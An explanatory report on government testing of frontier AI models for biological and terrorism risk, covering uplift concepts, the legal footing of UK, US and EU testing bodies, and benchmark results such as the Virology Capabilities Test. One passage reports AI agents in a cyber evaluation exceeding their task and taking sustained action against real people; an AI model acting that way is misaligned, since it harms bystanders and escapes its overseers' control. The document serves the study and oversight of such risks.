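# Government evaluation of frontier AI models for biological and terrorism-related risk

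## What governments are trying to find out, and the terms they use

Since late 2023, several governments have tested the most capable AI models to learn whether the models would help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a terrorist attack. Specialist government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of this work. They test private companies' models, in some cases before public release; this is called pre-deployment testing. Biological weapons fall under the wider category of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the usual grouping of weapons that can cause mass casualties.

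CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports remarks that Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, made in October 2026 about how AI might affect the danger from biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international expert consensus that better models are lowering the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. Governments test models partly to find out how far such judgements are right.

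The tests are meant to establish whether a model would enable biological harm by someone who could not cause it without the model. Any model with broad scientific training can provide a lot of information about biology, but facts that anyone can look up in a textbook give an attacker nothing new. A tester therefore needs to estimate both what a person could do with the model and what the same person could do without it. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, wrote that it wanted to assess the "counterfactual impact of models on bad actor capabilities".

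### What an attacker would need

To cause harm with a biological agent, a person would need intent, knowledge, materials and equipment, practical laboratory skill, and a way to avoid detection throughout. Too little of any one of these can stop the attempt. Additional knowledge may therefore help a person a great deal if knowledge was all they lacked, but not if they also have no laboratory.

Model tests measure some of these ingredients much better than others. Knowledge is the easiest to test, since testers can put questions to a model and have experts mark the answers. Skill is harder because much of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and seldom write it down. Testers can grade the advice a model gives a beginner, including its suggestions about why an experiment failed, but only a trial with real people in a laboratory shows whether the beginner then succeeds.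 For materials and detection, a test can show only what advice a model gives. It can't show whether a supplier would check its customers or the police would notice something odd, and it doesn't measure intent.

After its first year of work, AISI also acknowledged that risk is hard to judge from tests of an AI system alone, because factors outside the system matter too. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes "risk modelling", in which staff map specific pathways from a model's capabilities to harm in the world. Without such modelling, AISI wrote, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".

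Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on hands-on skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, treats it as one of the main barriers for novices and distinguishes gains in knowledge from gains in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They base this partly on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. That case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome the barrier, but not how often, and making explosives differs from working with living organisms. The disagreement affects how to interpret a model's high score on written questions, which overstates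 the danger if lack of skill stops most people, but is a much closer measure of it if not.

### Uplift, for novices and for experts

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it directly, researchers give one group the model and another the ordinary resources (commonly an internet connection), then compare the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, calls such comparisons "uplift studies".

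Suppose 4 in 100 people finish a task with the internet alone and 8 in 100 finish it with a model. The uplift can be correctly described as four percentage points or as a doubling. These descriptions leave very different impressions, so readers need the two underlying rates as well as the headline figure.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability beyond what other publicly available research or tools would allow, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. Last year's AI models are arguably publicly available tools too. If testers include them in the baseline, each new model could show only a small uplift even as the total help available to attackers grows every year.

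There is no agreed point at which uplift becomes "material". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, a model that would enable a non-expert "to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", and criticises the developer for not quantifying material uplift. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* does set a minimum scale of harm, counting only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties.

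That developer's threshold concerns non-experts, which matters because the same model can help different people in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what is known about these differences. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are limited by their lack of expertise and practical ability. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A scientist from a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than fundamentally new abilities. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more there because the state has more staff and equipment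 to make use of it.

Help to novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while help to trained scientists leaves about as many people able to attempt one but makes them faster or more ambitious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the debate over which effect dominates as unresolved. The question matters to governments because restricting what a public chatbot will answer does less about an insider, who, as Chan and colleagues point out, can get around the checks that stop outsiders. It also affects how to design a test. When the concern is an inexperienced attacker, AISI recommends asking the model questions that reflect that person's limited experience, perhaps by drawing on recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

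### Evaluations and threat assessments

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals, filters and account checks. Testers want them out of the way because a model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of its abilities. For this reason, AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version of a model as well as the version the public will get.

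In safeguard tests, evaluators leave a model's protections in place and measure how well they hold up against someone determined to get past them. Governments need these results as well as capability scores, because a highly capable model with strong safeguards poses a different problem from an equally capable model with weak ones, and a capability score alone doesn't measure that difference.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties and states that they are not pass/fail tests. The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

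Intelligence services produce another kind of product, the threat assessment. In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body within MI5 that reaches its judgements independently, sets the national threat level from international terrorism. MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* describes the level as a broad indication of how likely an attack is, on a scale from "low" (highly unlikely) to "critical" (highly likely in the near future). Analysts weigh the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and how soon an attack might come.

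An evaluation examines a tool, while a threat assessment examines people. A model could therefore score far higher than its predecessor without changing the threat level, if analysts saw no sign that anyone dangerous was using it. The two overlap on capability. Analysts who judge what a group could do need to know how a model might help it, and testers who design realistic scenarios need to know something about how real groups work. The testers' need is one reason the UK government began testing models itself. It argued in its founding paper that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses a related gap between what biosecurity tests of AI measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

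Testers rarely carry out dangerous tasks directly, because doing so could cause harm and might break national law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Instead, they often use harmless tasks that require similar abilities. The main kinds of evidence are fixed sets of questions (benchmarks), open-ended probing by experts, tests of AI agents that carry out several steps with software tools, and trials that compare how people perform with and without a model. Some of these trials take place in a wet lab, where people do biological work by hand. Records of real attempts at misuse are a separate kind of evidence.

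### The models in question

Governments concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ties its definition to the abilities of "today's most advanced models", so the set of frontier models changes over time, and a model that belonged to it in 2023 is well behind the frontier now. The definition also includes narrower systems that could cause harm.

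In biology, the narrower systems that matter most are biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data. A general-purpose model can explain a paper, plan an experiment or write code in ordinary language. A biological tool might predict a protein's shape from its sequence or propose a new protein. Until recently, operating one took a specialist, but general-purpose AI agents can now run such tools on a user's behalf. Testing either kind of system alone could therefore miss what the two can do together.

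A model's risk depends on who can use it as well as what it can do. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot cut off a user's access or recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most biological AI tools are open-weight, and one survey of 375 of them found safeguards of any form in only 3%. The strongest general-purpose models are closed, but open-weight models are not far behind. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Biology may not follow the same schedule, but if it does even roughly, a worrying result for a closed model is also an early warning about what anyone may be able to download within a year.

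### Why biology, and why terrorism is a separate question

Biology gets special attention partly because the harm can spread. An infectious agent reproduces, so the harm can grow out of proportion to the amount the attacker made, whereas an explosive does its damage once, in one place. *Measuring skill-based uplift* adds that biological work relies on equipment and supplies that are far more widely available than those needed for nuclear and radiological threats.

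The other reason is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve medicine or cause harm. Understanding how a virus infects cells helps a vaccine designer and could help an attacker. The British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new organisation to speed up the detection of outbreaks and the development of vaccines and treatments, with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warns that capable AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". For testers, dual use means that a high score in biology is both welcome and worrying. A model that refused every biological question would be of little use to a hospital laboratory. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluations to prioritise the abilities most closely tied to large-scale harm.

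Accidents in honest research are a different concern, which specialists call biosafety. Biosecurity, the subject here, is about deliberate or unauthorised acts.

Terrorism overlaps with all of this because it is defined by its purpose, whatever the means. According to ProtectUK, a British police site, the threat level covers Islamist, extreme right-wing, left-wing, anarchist and single-issue terrorism, as well as terrorism related to Northern Ireland. An attack of any of these kinds may involve no biology. McCallum's October speech also mentioned terrorists who want to use AI to "improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies". *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes this line along with a reference to AI-enabled drones. A biological weapon could also come from a state rather than from terrorists. A reassuring result on biology therefore leaves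 much of the terrorism risk unassessed, and testing a model cannot show who intends to do harm.

### How government testing began

In April 2023 the British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce's chair later recalled, in a progress report from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), that the responsible department had just one AI researcher that June. In the autumn President Biden signed an executive order that called for evaluations of whether AI could make CBRN threats easier to develop, among other measures. Days later, on 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and called for safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the second day a smaller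 group, without China, backed testing new models for national security risks before and after release. The group included ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These were statements of intent and created no legal duties. Britain turned its taskforce into the AISI, and the United States used the summit to announce its own institute, which NIST (2023), the federal standards agency, was to lead. The British institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies expected to release in 2024.

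## Which government bodies test models, and what entitles them to

No British law and no US federal law requires a developer to let the government test its models for biological risk. The testing institutes in both countries depend on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act took effect, though it started building the capacity to test models later than the two institutes did.

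### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament defines its powers. It studies risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it had about 100 staff in May 2026, some from British intelligence agencies and others from universities and technology companies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These intelligence links help the institute get the sensitive knowledge that biological testing requires.

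The institute has £360 million in government funding, but recruiting is hard. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up far larger pay packages at AI companies.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets its access by agreement. Its *Updates on AISI's work* mentions "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards, and researching how society can withstand AI-related harms. A memorandum like the one with Google DeepMind records what the two parties intend to do, and usually neither could enforce it in court.

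These arrangements have worked better than their legal weakness might suggest. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and late that year it and its US counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. The New York Times also reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that it shares such findings with the companies so they can try to fix the gaps.

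Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told the newspaper that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", but the institute has no regulatory power. Companies still decide what it sees and can decline to submit a model for testing. Its researchers also get no information about how developers train the top models, which makes biology results harder to interpret. A low score could mean that the developer kept hazardous material out of the training data, or that the testers failed to draw out knowledge the model has. Testers could tell which much more easily if they knew what was in the training data.

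AISI has also had to restrict its own testing. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause concerned cyber tests, and AISI published two studies of biological AI tools later in October.

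### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute after the executive order of October 2023. That order also required developers of the largest models to report the results of certain safety tests to the government, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. It gave officials a right to information about the tests but no right to run their own. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

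The institute's agreements with developers remained in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the original agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department told it to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and on the evaluations. The following month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and the development of CBRN weapons and explosives. The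 plan made CAISI the lead body for evaluating frontier models for these risks, in partnership with developers and agencies with relevant expertise. This is the current administration's clearest instruction to test for biological risk, but companies can refuse to take part because the plan is a policy document that binds only officials.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated memoranda. This brought the number of participating developers to five, not including Meta.

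NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out what the agreements allow:

- CAISI can evaluate models before they are public and assess them again afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models not yet released. NIST did not break down the total by subject, so it is unclear how many dealt with biology.

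By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the centre studies only hypothetical future systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain the term in *AISN #83*, in their account of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September.

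Biology remains within the remit of NIST's new Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its official description. CAISSI is to establish voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

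The centre has a broad remit and few resources. The New York Times put its 2026 budget at about $10 million. AISI's £360 million probably covers several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the newspaper described the British institute as larger and better funded. Chris Fall became the centre's director in spring 2026 after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out four days into the job. Reports emerged in June that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings, and Senator Budd's office (2026) responded with a letter asking the White House to let it publish where possible.

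### The Energy Department, the nuclear agency and Homeland Security

The government's weapons scientists work outside CAISI, many of them at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which do research in biology as well as nuclear physics. They contribute to testing mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that the institute set up in November 2024. Its founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. In May 2026, NIST said the taskforce was still active and regularly gave feedback on evaluations.

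The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear risk since 2024 and helped the company build a filter for worrying nuclear conversations. US law treats much nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a private company can't easily write good test questions on the subject for its model, or even mark the answers. Much more of the relevant science in biology is public, so companies and outside researchers can do a larger share of the testing. The nuclear arrangement is evidence that classified testing with a developer is feasible, but it doesn't show how much the government has done in biology.

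Homeland Security's role has shrunk, at least publicly. Under the 2023 executive order, the department studied how AI might affect CBRN threats and published a report in 2024. That order is no longer in force, and the department's remaining tasks are to coordinate with CAISSI and, through its cybersecurity agency, to help carry out the June 2026 cyber order. Neither task includes a separate programme for testing models on biology.

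According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI for national security also assigned the Energy Department to work with AI companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. This work could include joint testing, but its purpose is to protect the technology, not to measure what a model could help an attacker do.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

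On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route to pre-release testing and put the security agencies in charge of it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

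The same officials had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A company can use it to ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. That release may come well before the public one, although several news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. Under the order, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or permits.

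The order does not mention biology, chemistry or terrorism. It covers models based only on their cyber capability, so a model with exceptional biological skill but mediocre hacking ability would not be covered. This gap may be small for general-purpose models, since those that are best at hacking tend to be strong in science too. It is much larger for biological AI tools, which may have no hacking ability.

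It is unclear whether agencies that receive a covered model could also test it on biology during the 30 days. The order makes access subject to conditions on use and leaves the details to the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had decided to show it only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

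The framework appears to leave biology out. Its legal basis is an order about cyber capability, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. Only the framework's text could settle this, and a freedom-of-information request has not yet produced a public copy. For now, US testing for biological risk is still based on the Action Plan, CAISI's remit and its agreements with developers.

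The framework could still affect biological testing indirectly. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the programme, although the agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined. If developers come to see the NSA as their main contact for pre-release testing, CAISI may find it harder to get their time and early access to their models. The framework may also affect Britain. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. American companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily, and such a restriction could stop them from doing so.

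Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies in August that the framework exempted open-weight models for the time being, though the administration was considering whether to include them.

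### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. It places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and stricter duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which frontier models exceed. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble lists lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among these risks.

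The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these duties and has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can first require documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

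A provider that refuses access or otherwise breaches its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. Small developers can therefore be fined a larger share of their turnover, 15% in this example.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet its duties. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks for models with systemic risk: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN definition covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm such actors could do, so it includes help to experts as well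 as novices. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test their models against it, and send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. In most cases they must also bring in independent outside evaluators.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act, so Meta would have to show in another way that it had dealt with the same risks.

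The Commission is a market regulator and has no weapons laboratories or intelligence service, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. It therefore sought outside expertise, inviting bids in 2025 for technical help worth about €9 million in total. One of the six lots covers CBRN, and that contractor's tasks include modelling how harm could occur and developing and running evaluations. The contract gives the AI Office access to specialists, but not to the secret information about real threats that AISI can get from colleagues elsewhere in government.

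### Other governments

Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have AI safety institutes, but none has a substantial public record of testing models for biological risk. China has a larger one. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of a range of models for risks that included biological and chemical ones. It could not rule out that most of the models had reached the middle of its three levels of concern, and said firmer conclusions would need more detailed work on how harm might occur. Two months later a Chinese standards committee listed misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks in its national AI safety framework.

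China also requires security assessments of many public chatbots before launch, so it has some compulsory powers. But the published standard for those assessments mostly concerns prohibited content, and the laboratory that ran the biological tests is not the regulator.

### What voluntary and compulsory access each give a tester

The main advantage of voluntary access is that it comes early. AISI and CAISI have both tested models before release, when a developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. They have also received versions without the usual safeguards, and company staff can explain odd results. The EU's powers apply mainly once a model is on the market. The Act largely does not cover research and testing before then, although the duty to notify the Commission can arise earlier. Timing matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

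Where testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse almost any part of it without risking a fine. It can decline to sign an agreement, exclude a particular model, allow only a few days for testing, withhold its training methods, or supply only the public version with its safeguards in place. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to press it or to publish an embarrassing result, though there is no public evidence that this has changed a finding at either institute.

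Companies that refuse review may still face consequences in the United States. TechTarget questions whether review under the June order will be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts, and Conner calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The government can also stop a model's distribution by other means. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

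Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. While it was in force, officials worked with the company to strengthen security, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Export control gave the government no right to test models, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its customers for 18 days has a reason to cooperate when officials ask for early access. Congress could replace this informal pressure with a legal duty, and the Congressional Research Service notes one bill that would require evaluation of certain models before release.

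Under the EU's AI Act, a company can't lawfully refuse a valid demand for documents or access. It can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, argue over what access is technically appropriate, or keep the model off the European market. Capability evaluations need versions of the model without safeguards, which the Act does not expressly mention, so the Commission may have to establish that its right to access "through further appropriate technical means" covers them.

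A government body needs neither an agreement with the developer nor a legal power to test an open-weight model, because it can download the model and the developer cannot refuse access. Both institutes have tested Chinese open-weight models this way.

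## Tests of what models know about biology

Asking a model test questions is the cheapest way to find out what it knows about biology. Specialists write each question with a correct answer or a marking guide, and other specialists check them. Testers usually ask the model each question several times and average the marks, because its answer can change between attempts. They also give the questions to human experts and use their average score as a baseline for the model.

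### How a question becomes a score

Suppose a test asks why a student who weighs the same empty glass dish three times might get three different readings. A marking guide, or rubric, might give one point each for identifying a draught, a dish that is still warm from drying and a balance that isn't level, and a fourth for advising the student to let the dish cool, close the balance's doors and weigh it again. An answer that mentions only the draught and the tilted balance would get two points out of four.

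The testers could also turn this into a multiple-choice question that lists six possible causes, three of them correct. Many biology tests use exact match, a strict rule that gives a model the mark only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one. A model that picks the draught and the tilt but misses the warm dish scores zero. The same knowledge earns half marks in the other format, so percentages from tests with different formats are not comparable.

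A computer can mark multiple-choice answers instantly, but free-written answers need a reader. Experts are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly have another language model mark the answers against a rubric. RAND, an American research organisation, compared five ways of setting up such a grader and found that giving it a single rubric improved its marking most. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a grader they built for answers about common laboratory procedures, but they wanted a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

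Some testers use a panel of models as graders to reduce the effect of any one grader's mistakes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new open-weight model with 12 others. Three of these 13 models graded the free-response biology answers by majority vote, so each helped grade its own answers.

The expert baseline depends on who the experts were and what they had to do, so it needs as much scrutiny as the grading. SecureBio, a non-profit that makes several widely used biology tests, often gives its experts only some of the questions, while a model answers all of them. One expert in the baseline for its hardest test answered only two questions.

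### AISI's results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of two years of testing. For the report, AISI used two private sets of open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and interpreting results from computational tools. Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training.

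The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Most had PhDs, but AISI also accepted people with equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with a policy background might know less about laboratory technique than a working biologist, which would lower the baseline.

In 2022 the best models scored about 40% lower than the experts in biology. They passed the expert baseline at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above it. These percentages are relative to the experts' score. As a share of the available marks, the best score rose from roughly 23% in 2022 to roughly 61% in 2025. Chemistry scores were behind but catching up quickly.

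Models did even better on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. A model first beat the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could. The experts scored 44% in biology, and the best model scored almost 90% higher, which works out to about 83%. AISI considers this kind of advice particularly relevant to novices, and has separately studied whether novices with a model succeed in the laboratory.

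Models took longer to outscore experts on questions that include photographs. AISI based these questions on problems a beginner would meet in the lab, such as signs of contamination or an unclear instrument reading, and worded them as a beginner would. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks. Models first outscored the experts in mid-2025.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the results a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can and cannot do. AISI was more cautious, warning that its tests do not capture everything that determines real-world impact and that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do. The results cover only models released by October 2025, and AISI does not appear to have published newer scores on these question sets. Several generations of stronger models have come out since.

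The American centre has published even less about biology, though its evaluations of Chinese open-weight models include science questions. For DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, NIST reported using FrontierScience, an OpenAI test that mixes physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI had scientists write 60 of its research problems and a ten-point rubric to mark them. In July, CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was competitive with the leading open-weight models on "science and knowledge". These combined scores measure performance in science generally, so a model that is weak in biology could make up for it in physics.

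CAISI has commissioned more specialised work from SecureBio, whose *2025 in Review* mentions a biology research contract with the centre and a part in an EU AI Office contract for biology evaluations. The first benchmark from the centre's research agreement with the company Scale AI appeared in October 2026, but it concerns chemistry (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*).

### The Virology Capabilities Test

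The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known public measure of what models know about practical virology. It has 322 questions, many with images, about problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. PhD-level virologists wrote the questions, many of which depend on tacit knowledge. According to SecureBio, the test concentrates on dual-use methods and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

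Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, reports that OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all.

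The virologists' score of 22.1% understates how much of their subject they know, because the test uses exact match. Each question has between four and ten statements, and misjudging one makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right (0.78 to the sixth power), and someone who judged 90% correctly would get 53%. On these assumptions, the gap between 22% and 52% on questions comes from a much smaller gap on individual statements, between 78% and about 90%. The model is still clearly ahead, but the scores don't mean that it knows more than twice as much virology.

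SecureBio revised the test in July 2026, and it now has 279 questions. Reflection AI tested its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no images. Beam scored 52% and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which came from the older version of the test, including its images. But models anyone can download now far exceed the expert baseline, at least on the questions without images.

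### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark is meant to cover bacteria and the non-biological parts of an attack, both of which a virology test leaves out. Its 1,010 open-ended prompts cover all stages of an attack, from early planning to avoiding detection. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot test on one open model, which the paper does not name for security reasons.

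The benchmark has no answer key, so 15 specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated the model's answers on criteria including accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public. The team had taken steps to reduce refusals, and the model declined only about 8% of the prompts. After the team removed some irrelevant answers, 942 remained.

The model's answers were often accurate but usually too vague to act on. They averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy and 4.8 for completeness, where a 4 means the detail is unlikely to be enough to carry out the task and a 6 means it might be. The average hazard rating was 3.4 out of 10.

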